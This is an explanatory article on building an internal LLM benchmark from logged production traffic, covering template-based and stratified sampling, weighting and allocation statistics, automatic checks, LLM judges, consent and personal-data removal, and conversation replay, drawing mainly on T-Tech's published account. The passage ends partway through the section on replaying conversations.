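# Building an internal benchmark from production traffic: sampling, automatic checks, LLM judges and human validation

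## What is a benchmark built from production traffic, and why build one?

Organisations that run large language models (LLMs) replace them often. A new model may be cheaper or write better, but someone has to decide whether it will do the organisation's own work at least as well as the old one. An internal benchmark helps with that decision by testing every candidate model on the same private set of requests and scoring the answers with a set procedure. The requests come from logs of production traffic, which is what real users and applications have sent to a deployed model.

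The fullest published account of such a benchmark is *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026). It describes how T-Tech, a company that runs language models on its own hardware for its staff and software, sampled its logs, scored models on the sample and trained a new model, T-pro-2.1, to fix the weaknesses it found.

### One request, from log to score

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that her kettle arrived broken and she wants a refund. The shop's support application inserts her message, her order record and the refund policy into a prompt template, which is fixed text with gaps for the parts that vary. The template includes instructions for the model to return a JSON object (structured text that other software can read) with a complaint category, a refund amount and a reply of at most 80 words. The model answers, and the server logs the exchange.

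Some weeks later, an engineer samples this record, removes the customer's name and order number, and adds the request to a test set, along with everything else the model saw at the time. To test a new model, the engineer sends it the stored request and scores its answer.

The old model's logged answer cannot serve as the standard because nobody has established that it was right. Users' later actions are an unreliable guide too. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* gives an example from a system that warns developers about passwords and keys left in their code. A developer may close a warning because it was false, because she has replaced the key, or because she has accepted the risk, and the product data can look much the same in each case.

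A deterministic verifier is a program that always returns the same verdict on the same output. It can handle much of the kettle request by checking that the JSON is valid, the refund is under the policy limit and the reply has no more than 80 words. To check the category, it also needs a gold answer, which is a reference that humans have written or approved. Once an annotator has recorded "damaged goods", the verifier simply compares the category in the output with that answer.

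Such a program can't check whether the reply is courteous and explains clearly what happens next, so the engineer uses an LLM judge for this. The judge is a second language model instructed to read the request and the reply and return a verdict, often with a checklist of criteria specific to that request. Judges make mistakes, so human annotators label a sample of the same answers, and the engineer measures how often the judge and the humans agree. The results over hundreds or thousands of requests make up the model's score.

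Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar refund task for an agent, a model that acts through software tools. Programs check that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and left the ticket resolved, while an LLM judge assesses empathy and clarity. In general, Anthropic recommends deterministic graders where possible, LLM graders where necessary and human graders for additional validation.

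### Why public benchmarks can mislead

Building a benchmark from production traffic takes work, whereas public benchmarks are free. Dropbox started with public question-answering datasets when it built Dash, its workplace search assistant. Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025) report in *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* that these datasets gave useful early signals but missed the many uncommon ways real people phrase things. The team then built test sets from the logs of Dropbox employees using Dash.

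Public tests can also differ from an organisation's work in what they cover. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with questions that people really put to chatbots. The benchmarks lean towards science and fact lookup, whereas users more often want knowledge they can apply and explanations with some structure. (The users had all agreed to share their conversations, so they may not be typical either.)

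An English benchmark can also miss failures that occur in another language. One of T-Tech's tests covers function calling, in which a model writes a call to another program and fills in its arguments. The open model Qwen3-32B scores 63.13 on the English version of a public function-calling benchmark and 54.03 on T-Tech's Russian adaptation. Annotators reviewing production logs found that models usually picked the right function but then failed to fill in the arguments in Russian, which an English test would not have exposed. The requests also differ in format. T-Tech's logged requests contain many rules about JSON fields, whereas public instruction-following tests mostly use synthetic English prompts.

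These differences can change which model looks best. Tsymboi and colleagues report scores on Arena Hard Ru, a public set of hard Russian prompts, and on the company's in-house Arena. All four models here run without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Arena Hard Ru | In-house Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 96.87 | 65.83 |
| T-pro-2.1 | 93.87 | 69.57 |
| T-Pro-2.0 | 90.36 | 57.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.76 | 59.49 |

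The order reverses in both the top and bottom pairs. The top pair needs some care because T-Tech trained T-pro-2.1 partly on samples of the same traffic it used for the test. A version trained without internal data scores 66.8 on the in-house Arena, so most of the 3.7-point lead over Qwen3-235B depends on that data. In the bottom pair, which does not include T-pro-2.1, the model that leads by 4.6 points on the public set trails by 2.0 points on the company's own requests.

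Models may also have seen public tests before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public code repositories. OpenAI probed three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original human fix or verbatim details of the problem for certain tasks. It also audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found that 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

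OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. In July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

Private logs help with the first of these problems but do not eliminate it for a company that trains on its own traffic. T-Tech, for example, had to keep its test items out of the training data and delete near-duplicates. Private logs do not fix faulty grading, because a badly written check rejects good answers in a private benchmark just as it does in a public one.

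*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) analyses 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and repeatedly finds that strong public benchmark scores fail to carry over into useful work. These cases can show that the problem is real in several fields, but they cannot establish how often it occurs.

### Why not simply test on live users?

The obvious alternative is an A/B test, in which the organisation sends a random share of live requests to the new model and the rest to the old one, then compares the results. Anthropic says these tests measure actual user outcomes, which no stored test set can do. But they take days or weeks and need enough traffic.

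Detecting a small difference between two models can take thousands of requests. Suppose the old model handles 80% of requests successfully and the new one 82%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisation needs about 6,000 requests with known outcomes for each model. An application that receives 100 requests a day would take four months to supply both sets.

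Six months after its introduction, T-Tech's adapted model was serving 116 million requests a month from over 200 internal applications, about half of the platform's traffic. That averages roughly 580,000 monthly requests per application, which is plenty for an A/B test, but a long tail of applications receives far less. According to Tsymboi and colleagues, applications in the tail come and go before any one of them gathers enough traffic for a reliable test. New model generations also arrive every quarter, so the four-month test in the example above would finish after the next generation was out.

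An internal benchmark avoids this problem by pooling requests from many applications and giving the same requests to every model. T-Tech samples the queries for its in-house Arena from a pool of about 100,000 a month. The company can learn that a candidate model is worse without giving any user a bad answer.

Testing on stored traffic doesn't show the company how users respond. GitHub tests on stored data first, then runs an online experiment. Its team cut false alarms by 95% on a stored dataset while keeping the share of real credentials it caught within a preset limit, and decided that this result justified starting an online experiment.

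### What T-Tech decided to measure

Before choosing its targets, T-Tech had three annotators label 2,500 responses from the platform. They assigned each response one primary failure from six categories, and a majority vote decided the label. Classification errors made up 36.0%, formatting errors 21.0%, knowledge-base errors 19.0% and other failures to follow instructions 16.9%. Answers in the wrong language accounted for 5.0%, and the remaining 2.1% fit no other category. The shares add up to 100% with no category for a correct answer, so they show how common each type of failure is among the failures, but not how often the models fail.

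Tsymboi and colleagues add formatting to the other instruction failures, for a total of 37.9%, and call instruction following the largest single target. Its lead over classification is so small that another sample could easily have put classification first. With 2,500 responses, the 1.9-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points. The annotators also disagreed a fair amount, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

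Their second, stronger reason is that a program can check many instruction failures, which makes them easy to score and train against. They argue that classification errors rarely offer a clean training signal in the fast mode the company needs. This argument applies only to training. Classification is convenient for measurement because one gold label is enough to score an item. Knowledge-base errors depend largely on model size, and the team left them to general training.

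The six categories cover only text replies. Requests with tools, about 12% of traffic, went through a separate human review, which made function calling another target. The third target was the company's own mix of tasks, which public training data matches poorly.

Four in-house benchmarks follow from this:

- The in-house Arena samples requests across the platform, scoring classification and information extraction against gold answers, and summarisation and content generation by pairwise judging, in which a judge sees two answers to one request and picks the better.
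- The in-house IFEval has 1,000 logged prompts and about 1,800 small programs that check constraints such as required JSON fields.
- The in-house BFCL compares a model's function calls with calls that human experts have accepted, and never executes them, because the tools are live systems.
- SmartSearch gives a model a question to answer by searching the company's wiki, and an LLM judge checks the claims and citations in its answer.

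Tsymboi and colleagues describe all four as derived from logged traffic. Expert annotators wrote the SmartSearch questions, so that description fits the first three better.

### WildChat, WildBench and Arena-Hard

Testing models on logged conversations predates T-Tech, and the best-known public versions date from 2024. Such tests first required a large set of logs that anyone could use. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built one, *WildChat*, by offering free access to ChatGPT's underlying models to people who agreed to have their conversations collected. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered just over a million conversations in 68 languages. In a sample of the English ones, 61.9% were requests for creative writing or similar assistance and only 6.7% were about coding.

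Collection continued, and the later data show that raw logs can be untidy. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end of a version of the dataset that runs to July 2025. The paper uses only conversations from before September 2024, to avoid most of the activity that was not really conversation.

In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) turned WildChat into a benchmark. They removed very short and very long queries, conversations of more than five turns, non-English and toxic material, and near-duplicates. Three LLMs then rated the difficulty of each remaining task, and the researchers dropped any task that all three rated easy. They drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks in roughly the category proportions of the original data, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024. Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions for the LLM judge.

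Arena-Hard drew on a different source, Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 of its prompts and built an automatic pipeline, BenchBuilder, to select from them. The pipeline sorts the prompts into about 4,000 topics, and an LLM gives each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it has, such as specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. The pipeline discards prompts that score below 6 and topics that average below 5. The final benchmark has 500 prompts, two from each of 250 of the remaining topics.

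Criteria like these favour technical problems. Lin and colleagues found that coding and debugging made up over 57% of Arena-Hard, whereas classification made up 55.5% of requests in one slice of T-Tech's traffic. A company with that workload could learn something from Arena-Hard about a model's general ability, but little about how well it sorts support tickets.

### Representative sets and hard sets

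Arena-Hard is a hard set. An organisation can build its own hard set by collecting requests from its logs that earlier models got wrong. Anthropic recommends starting this way, with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A representative set has the same mix of requests as the traffic, or comes with enough information about its mix for analysts to reweight the results to match the traffic.

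Hard prompts are useful for telling models apart because most models do well on easy ones. Li and colleagues compared 250 prompts that BenchBuilder had picked from WildChat with 250 picked at random. With the hard prompts, the confidence intervals of the two models' scores did not overlap for 86.7% of model pairs, against 75.6% with the random ones. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes was 91.5% for the hard prompts and 45.5% for the random ones. However, those votes came from visitors to one website, and a company's own users may want something else.

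However, a test set of only hard requests doesn't measure how often a model will fail in use. Suppose 5% of a company's requests are hard. The old model fails on 60% of these and the new one on 40%. On the other 95% of requests, the old model fails 2% of the time and the new one 4%. Over all traffic, the old model's failure rate is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.9%, and the new model's is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 4% = 5.8%. Switching to the new model would therefore make the service slightly worse, even though its failure rate on hard requests is 20 points lower.

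WildBench falls in between. Its mix of task categories resembles WildChat's, but it leaves out the easy tasks, so a failure rate on WildBench does not estimate the failure rate in WildChat. In the example, the company can do the calculation only because it knows that hard requests are 5% of its traffic. Without that figure, it could not have learned that the new model was the worse choice, however many hard requests it tested.

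## How should test items be sampled from the traffic?

A random sample of logged requests matches the production traffic, but many of the requests will be nearly identical. Applications build their prompts from templates, so thousands of requests may differ only in an order number or a pasted message. Tsymboi and colleagues report that such requests dominate T-Tech's traffic.

Suppose a month's log holds 9,100 requests from three templates: 8,100 to sort support tickets, 900 to summarise phone calls and 100 to draft contract clauses. A random sample of 130 requests would contain about 116 tickets, 13 call summaries and one contract clause. There is a 24% chance that it would contain no contract clauses.

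This sample is fine for estimating the month's average pass rate, since most of the month's requests are support tickets. But the company learns almost nothing from a single contract clause about how a model handles that kind of work.

Choosing requests for their variety solves this problem, but unusual requests then replace ordinary ones and the sample becomes less representative of the traffic.

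### Four samplers

Tsymboi and colleagues compared four ways of drawing a test set from their monthly pool of about 100,000 queries. The simplest, uniform random sampling, gives every query the same chance of selection.

Greedy max-min sampling selects requests that vary in wording. It starts with one random request, then repeatedly adds the request that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the set, until the set is full. The method favours unusual requests, because a request that resembles nothing else in the log is always far from the set.

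*#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) samples queries for variety in what users want. ChatGPT tags the intentions in each query, and a clean-up step merges tags that mean the same thing. The sampler goes through the queries from most tags to fewest and keeps each one that adds a tag not yet covered. At the end of the list, it clears its record of covered tags and repeats with the remaining queries until it has enough queries.

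Lu and colleagues designed #InsTag to choose training data, where complicated examples can help. The 6,000 queries they selected averaged 16.56 tags each, compared with 4.48 in the full pool. A test set chosen this way would be much more complicated than what users normally send.

T-Tech's own method is template-based and has four steps:

1. A parser splits each prompt into its structural parts and masks whatever varies, such as numbers, identifiers and long strings. Two refund requests with different order numbers and customer messages now look the same.
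2. Locality-sensitive hashing groups the prompts whose masked versions are nearly identical, and a majority vote within each group settles the wording of its template.
3. Within each template, greedy max-min picks requests that differ from one another in the masked parts.
4. The number of requests picked from each template is proportional to the square root of the template's count in the pool.

Comparing every pair among 100,000 prompts would take about 5 billion comparisons. The locality-sensitive hashing in step 2 greatly reduces that number. It gives each text a set of short codes that similar texts are likely to share, so the program only compares texts with matching codes.

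MinHash, a common version, cuts each text into short overlapping runs of words and puts all the possible runs in a random order. A text's code is the first of its own runs in that order. The probability that two texts get the same code equals their overlap, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either. A program might repeat this with 100 random orders, divide the codes into 20 bands of five, and call two texts a match if all five codes are the same in at least one band. Texts with 80% overlap would then match more than 99.9% of the time, and texts with 30% overlap about 5% of the time.

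According to Tsymboi and colleagues, this works better than grouping prompts by their opening words. It brings together formatting variants of one task and separates tasks whose prompts begin alike.

The square root in step 4 is a compromise between matching the traffic's proportions and sampling all templates equally. In the three-template example, the square roots are 90, 30 and 10, so a set of 130 would have 90 tickets, 30 call summaries and 10 contract clauses. Survey statisticians have long used the same rule. Statistics Canada (2023) lists it as a case of power allocation, in which each group's sample is proportional to the group's size raised to some power, here one half.

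### How far do the samples drift from the traffic?

Tsymboi and colleagues measure variety by the average TF-IDF cosine distance between pairs of selected prompts. This distance is 0 for prompts that use the same words in the same proportions and 1 for prompts with no words in common. Rare words affect it more than common ones.

They measure drift with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two sets of shares. Let P be each service's share of the pool, Q its share of the sample, and M the average of the two. The distance is

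√( ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M) )

where the sums run over all services. It is 0 when the shares are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when the pool and the sample have no service in common.

Suppose each of the three templates belongs to a different service. Square-root sampling lowers the largest service's share from 89% to 69%, and raises the others from 10% to 23% and from 1% to 8%. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the original and sampled shares is 0.22.

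The table gives T-Tech's results for three of the samplers. "Model" is the model that the request was originally sent to.

| Sampler | Variety | Drift by service | Drift by task type | Drift by prompt length | Drift by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.001 |
| Template-based | 0.953 | 0.281 | 0.015 | 0.098 | 0.122 |
| Greedy max-min | 0.944 | 0.683 | 0.019 | 0.295 | 0.403 |

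#InsTag drifts by 0.342 on the model and by 0.145 on task type, where even greedy max-min drifts by only 0.019. Tsymboi and colleagues put this down to its preference for rare kinds of task.

They conclude that the template method is the only one that improves coverage "without sacrificing representativeness", and add that it keeps task type, prompt length and service close to production. The figures bear this out for task type and length, but not for service. A drift of 0.281 is far better than greedy max-min's 0.683, but random sampling manages 0.001. It is also larger than the 0.22 in the example, where the biggest service lost 20 points of its share. (The 0.22 assumes base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms it would be 0.18, and T-Tech's drift would look worse by comparison.)

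Some drift of this kind is unavoidable, because taking square roots reduces the sample share of any service whose requests come from a few large templates. The template method gives up some representativeness for variety, but it loses much less than greedy max-min does for the same gain in variety.

The distances also measure only how far each sample is from the pool, which is a small part of T-Tech's traffic. They would not show whether the pool is unrepresentative of that traffic.

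The variety scores measure differences in wording, and two prompts with few words in common may still test the same ability. The comparison covers only what the samples contain, so it does not show whether the more varied sample finds more failures or ranks models more reliably.

### Why unequal samples need weights

A company can correct for drift between templates when it calculates the score, provided it has kept a count of the requests in each. Suppose a model passes 0.9 of the support tickets, 0.6 of the call summaries and 0.3 of the contract clauses. Its pass rate over all traffic is

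(8,100 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.3) / 9,100 = 0.864.

The square-root sample has 90, 30 and 10 items. A plain average over these gives

(90 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.3) / 130 = 0.785.

The plain average is almost 8 points too low, and a larger sample with the same proportions would be just as far off.

The remedy is to score each stratum separately and then weight it by its share of traffic. (A stratum is any group of requests sampled and scored as a unit, here a template.) Let Nₕ be the number of logged requests in stratum h, N the total number, and pₕ the pass rate among the tested items from that stratum. The stratified estimate is

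score = Σ (Nₕ / N) × pₕ

which in the example is 0.890 × 0.9 + 0.099 × 0.6 + 0.011 × 0.3 = 0.864. Another way to get the same answer is to let every tested item count for the number of logged requests it represents. Each ticket counts for 90 requests, each call summary for 30 and each contract clause for 10.

Leaving out the weights can make the worse model score higher. Suppose a candidate model passes 0.87 of the tickets, 0.75 of the summaries and 0.60 of the clauses. Its unweighted average is 0.822, above the old model's 0.785, but its pass rate over all traffic is 0.855, below the old model's 0.864.

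*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples. The proof holds for any choice of strata and any division of the sample among them, as long as every stratum supplies at least one item and items are drawn at random within each stratum.

T-Tech's method does not meet the second condition, because greedy max-min selection favors unusual requests within each template. If unusual tickets are harder than ordinary ones, the measured pass rate on tickets will be too low, and weighting by template cannot correct it. T-Tech's account of how it built the Arena doesn't mention weights either. A company that wants both variety and a sound average could keep the templates and the square-root rule but draw at random within each template. It could put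 the greedy picks in a separate hard set.

Some selection methods give most requests no chance of being selected. Kulkarni and colleagues describe Dropbox's query sets as representative because the team built them by ranking the top queries from employees' logs. A set of top queries covers common requests well but leaves out the uncommon phrasings that led Dropbox to use its logs. Weighting can't correct this because the set contains no examples of those phrasings.

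### How many items should each stratum get?

The answer depends partly on the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary from one sample to another. For the stratified estimate it is

SE = √( Σ (Nₕ / N)² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ )

where nₕ is the number of items tested in stratum h. (This leaves out a small correction for drawing from a finite log.) With the square-root sample, the standard error is 0.0295, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.864 ± 0.058.

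The next table compares four ways of dividing 130 items among the three templates. An unstratified random sample of the same size would have a standard error of 0.0301.

| Allocation | Tickets | Summaries | Clauses | Plain average | Standard error of weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 44 | 43 | 43 | 0.602 | 0.0409 |
| Square root | 90 | 30 | 10 | 0.785 | 0.0295 |
| Proportional | 116 | 13 | 1 | 0.865 | 0.0286 |
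| Neyman | 108 | 20 | 2 | 0.845 | 0.0281 |

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the traffic, so the plain average is almost right without weights. Neyman allocation gives the smallest possible standard error by making nₕ proportional to Nₕ × Sₕ, where Sₕ is the standard deviation of the results within the stratum. For pass-or-fail results, Sₕ is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)).

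*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives both rules by minimising a sum of terms of the form aₕ/nₕ. At the best allocation, adding one item to any stratum reduces the sum by the same amount, since otherwise moving items between strata would reduce it further. That makes nₕ proportional to √aₕ. For the squared standard error, aₕ is (Nₕ/N)² × Sₕ², as in the formula above, which gives Neyman allocation. A tester who knows nothing about the variation in each stratum can instead minimise a worst-case bound, where aₕ is (Nₕ/N)², which gives proportional allocation.

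In the example, Neyman allocation improves very little on proportional allocation because Sₕ differs little between strata with ordinary pass rates. Sₕ is 0.3 at a pass rate of 0.9 and peaks at 0.5 when the pass rate is 0.5. *Stratification*, a chapter on survey sampling, says the gain is usually small and proportional allocation is often preferred in practice. It adds that Neyman allocation is best for only one variable. The best allocation for measuring the old model may therefore be a poor one for a new model that fails on different requests.

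The tester also has to know Sₕ before testing. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese language models, estimates it from a pilot sample of 5% of each stratum. But a small pilot gives a noisy estimate, and Cai and Rafi found that this noise can make Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced split (cited in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, 2026). *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes updating the allocation as results come in, while continuing to test strata whose variation is still uncertain.

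Liu and colleagues avoid a pilot by having a smaller, cheaper model answer every question ten times. Questions on which its answers disagree go into different strata from those on which they agree. In one experiment, they used a 2-billion-parameter model to plan tests of a 9-billion-parameter model on 3,000 questions. The mean squared error, as a percentage of that under uniform sampling, was 91.4% with proportional allocation, 90.9% with equal allocation, 86.3% with square-root allocation and 83.7% with their approximation of Neyman allocation. True Neyman allocation reached 82.8%, but it cannot be used in practice because it depends on knowing the results.

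Square-root allocation beat proportional allocation here but did slightly worse in the three-template example, so neither is always more precise. The differences are also modest, since even the 82.8% means only a 9% reduction in typical error. The questions all had answers that a program could extract and check, and Liu and colleagues caution that open-ended tasks would be harder.

Proportional allocation is the safe choice for a company that wants only one overall score. In the example, square-root allocation raises the standard error by 3% but includes ten contract clauses instead of one. That seems worthwhile for a company that also cares about its smaller applications, although ten items still give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. If three of them pass, the 95% margin is about 28 points either way.

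The size of the whole set depends on the margin of error that is acceptable. For a simple random sample when the true rate is 50%, Statistics Canada's manual *Survey Methods and Practices* gives a margin of 4.4 points with 500 items and 3.1 points with 1,000, so doubling the sample cuts the margin by about 30%. The size of the log hardly matters once it is large. A margin of 5 points takes about 400 items whether the log holds 100,000 requests or 10 million.

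Scoring each application separately requires many more items. Thirty items from each of 200 applications would make a set of 6,000, and each application's score could still be off by 18 points. *Stratification* describes a balanced allocation that gives every stratum a guaranteed minimum and divides the rest in proportion to size. A company with 200 applications may prefer to reserve the minimum for the few it most needs to check.

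### Choosing the strata

Stratifying helps most when results are similar within each stratum but differ between strata. Templates make natural strata because requests from the same template involve the same kind of work. A company can also divide its traffic by task type, application or prompt length.

Stratifying on several features at once can leave very few items in each stratum. T-Tech matched its in-house function-calling benchmark to traffic on four features: the subject area, the number of tools available, the stage of the dialogue and the number of steps taken. If each feature had only four levels, there would be 256 combinations, and a set of 1,000 items would have about four for each. Liu and colleagues tried two, three, five and eight strata and got the lowest error with five. Using fewer left easy and hard questions mixed together, and using eight left too few items in each stratum.

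Some items will drop out of the set because no program can check them, so the company should recalculate the weights after building it, whatever the strata. If the dropped items within a stratum have something in common, reweighting will not correct for their absence.

Stratifying by task type requires assigning each request to a type. T-Tech does this with an LLM classifier. The classifier's labels matched the consensus of human annotators for 99.6% of requests labelled as classification, 97.8% for summarisation, 92.1% for content generation and 90.6% for information extraction. The comparison excluded tool calls and miscellaneous requests, which together make up about 23% of traffic.

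The comparison also covers only requests on which the annotators reached a consensus. The ones they disagreed about are probably harder for the classifier too, so its accuracy over all requests is likely to be lower.

Classification errors damage the scores for individual tasks more than the overall score. Liu and colleagues' proof holds for any division of the traffic, including one based on mistaken labels, as long as the same labels are used for both sampling and weighting. But if 9.4% of the requests labelled as information extraction belong elsewhere, the same share of the results reported for that task comes from other tasks. T-Tech also chooses its scoring method by task type, so a mislabelled request may be scored with the wrong method.

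### Requests, users and the time window

So far every logged request has counted equally, but the sample can instead be weighted so that every user counts equally. For example, a batch program might send 900,000 requests a month on behalf of 50 people and get a good answer 95% of the time, while a chat assistant sends 100,000 requests from 5,000 people and gets a good answer 70% of the time. The success rate is then 92.5% when weighted by requests and about 70% when weighted by users. The request figure is more useful for planning the automated work, and the user figure is closer to what most employees experience.

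Pinterest makes the same distinction when it measures how often people see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) defines prevalence as the share of views that go to such posts, and user reach as the share of a day's active users who saw at least one. Reach is harder to estimate because each person counts once, however many of these posts they saw. One possible design is to sample users first and then views from each user. A company that wants to weight its benchmark by user could do the same with requests, if its logs show who sent each one.

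The company also has to decide how many weeks of logs to draw from. T-Tech uses one month because that matches its production cycle, and it found that no task type's share differed by more than three percentage points in a separate period. A window of a few days could miss work that happens only at the end of the month, or include a one-off batch job that isn't normal traffic. Plotting the number of requests per day before sampling takes little effort and can reveal unusual activity, such as the spikes in the later WildChat data.

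### Sampling for rare failures

Some failures are serious but rare, such as revealing one customer's details to another. If 0.5% of requests fail this way, a representative set of 1,000 will contain about five cases, which is too few to measure the rate well or learn what causes the failures.

If some signal predicts which requests are risky, the company can test more of those and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose a lightweight classifier flags 20,000 out of a million requests, and 20% of the flagged requests fail, against 0.1% of the others. The total is then 4,980 failures, a rate of 0.498%.

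A random sample of 2,000 requests would contain about ten failures. A sample of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged requests would contain about 201, of which 200 come from the flagged group. Each flagged item represents 20 logged requests and each unflagged item 980, so the estimated rate is

(200 × 20 + 1 × 980) / 1,000,000 = 0.498%.

This is called inverse-probability weighting because an item's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. Without the weights, the failure rate would appear to be 10%.

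The company finds 20 times as many failures this way, but the standard error falls only from 0.157 to 0.101 percentage points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where each additional failure in the sample raises the estimated number of failing requests by 980. Under Neyman allocation, the company would test only about 410 flagged requests and draw the rest of the sample from the unflagged group. It would find fewer failures, about 84, but the standard error would fall to 0.087 points, making this sample better for measuring the failure rate and worse for collecting examples.

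Pinterest's system applies the same principle with a continuous risk score. Each day it considers every post that received at least one view. An existing safety model has given each post a risk score s, and the logs give its number of views C. The chance that a given draw selects the post is proportional to

C^ν × (s^γ + ε).

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect a post's chance of being sampled. If both are 0, every post has the same chance. The small constant ε keeps the chance above zero even for posts that the safety model classifies as harmless. New posts without a score receive the day's median score so that they can still be sampled.

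An LLM then labels the selected posts. Let Y be 1 if a post breaks the rule and 0 if it does not, and let p be its chance of selection on each draw. The estimate is

prevalence = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p).

The risk score affects which posts get a label, but not what the label is. If the score gets worse, the confidence interval widens, but the estimate should not shift systematically. When Pinterest updates the safety model, it checks that the old and new scores give the same prevalence within the margin of error.

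Dobi and colleagues compared this method with sampling by views alone over a year of daily runs. For the same number of labels, the share of violations in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high with this method in three policy areas. As the classifier example shows, the gain in precision can be much smaller than the gain in failures found.

Their evidence on precision comes from a simulation with 300,000 artificial posts, 0.5% of which broke the rules. Sampling by risk and views gave narrower confidence intervals than sampling by views alone. The simulated risk scores separated violations from other posts well, averaging 0.8 for violations and 0.2 for the rest. A company with less accurate risk scores should expect to gain less.

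Pinterest also tracks an effective sample size to detect very uneven weights. It is (Σa)² / Σa², where a is each item's weight, C/p. In the classifier example, the effective sample size is about 1,040 for the 2,000 tested requests. The estimate is still more precise than one from 2,000 random requests, because the classifier helps predict failures, which the formula ignores. A team should therefore also check the confidence interval before rejecting a sample for its low effective size.

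Measuring small changes in a rare failure takes many labels, even with a good risk score. Pinterest labels 50,000 posts a day in one policy area and can detect a relative change of 6.0% from one week to the next, such as a rise in prevalence from 0.50% to 0.53%. In a second area it needs 100,000 labels a day to detect a 6.5% change, and in a third it needs 10,000 a day to detect a 5.0% change. These figures assume an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level.

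To reach this sensitivity, Pinterest averages its daily estimates over seven days. This divides the standard error by √7, or about 2.6, if the errors on different days are independent, which Dobi and colleagues treat as the best case. They also found that, in many policy areas, labelling decisions and changes in the mix of topics move the daily figure more than sampling error does. Collecting more labels would not by itself fix either problem.

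Because an internal benchmark tests models that haven't been deployed yet, a risk score based on the old model's mistakes may not predict the new model's. The weights would still keep the estimate unbiased, but new kinds of failure would mostly appear among the requests rated safe, few of which are sampled.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, suggest several signals for finding rare failures, including retries, unusually long exchanges and particular sequences of tool calls. Each signal misses some failures. For example, a classifier finds only the kinds of problems it was built to detect, and negative feedback misses problems that users do not report. Husain and Shankar advise teams to include some random requests in every batch, for a chance of finding failures that none of the signals describe. A team that also records each request's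 probability of selection can use the whole batch to estimate a failure rate. It can use the same design to choose which of a judge's verdicts people should review.

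## How does a logged request become a test that can be run again?

A log entry records what one model received and what it answered. To test another model on the same request, an engineer needs the full input, including the system prompt (the application's standing instructions), the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents the application inserted and the definitions of the available tools. The engineer also has to remove personal data, decide what happens when the new model calls a tool and, for many tasks, supply a correct answer. Each step rules out some requests, so the finished test set can differ from the traffic even when the original sample matched it.

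### Consent and personal data

An organisation must first establish which logs it may use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data, and software removed account-linked identifiers and other identifying information before the analysis.

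They left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (which other companies' software uses to reach the models) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also left out conversations with file attachments, which their software could not yet process. Their misbehaviour rates therefore apply only to the remaining ChatGPT traffic.

Suppose 15% of conversations have attachments, and a model fails on 8% of those and 2% of the others. Its true failure rate is 2.9%, but a test without attachments would give 2.0%. Weighting cannot correct this, just as it cannot correct for the phrasings missing from Dropbox's query sets.

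A company that tests on its own staff's requests has fewer people to ask for permission. T-Tech uses only internal, work-related requests, anonymises them and keeps all processing on its own machines. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) also draws on employees' sessions with OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands. The employer authorised the research in advance. The team screened each session for names, passwords, private addresses and proprietary material, and a person then reviewed every task. The team rejected any task they could not make safe without changing its meaning.

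Removing personal data carelessly can ruin a test. If the engineer deletes every date from the order record in the kettle example, no model can tell whether the refund period has expired. It is better to shift all the dates by the same number of days and to use one invented name throughout. Lv and colleagues similarly replace private files with stand-ins that behave the same way.

### Replaying a conversation

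Many logged requests come from the middle of a conversation. Prefix replay keeps the conversation up to and including one of the user's messages, deletes everything after it and has the new model write the next reply. Suppose a customer reports a broken kettle, the old model asks for a photo, and she answers that she has thrown the kettle away. The new model replies to that answer. The old model offered a refund at this point, but the new one might ask for the photo again.

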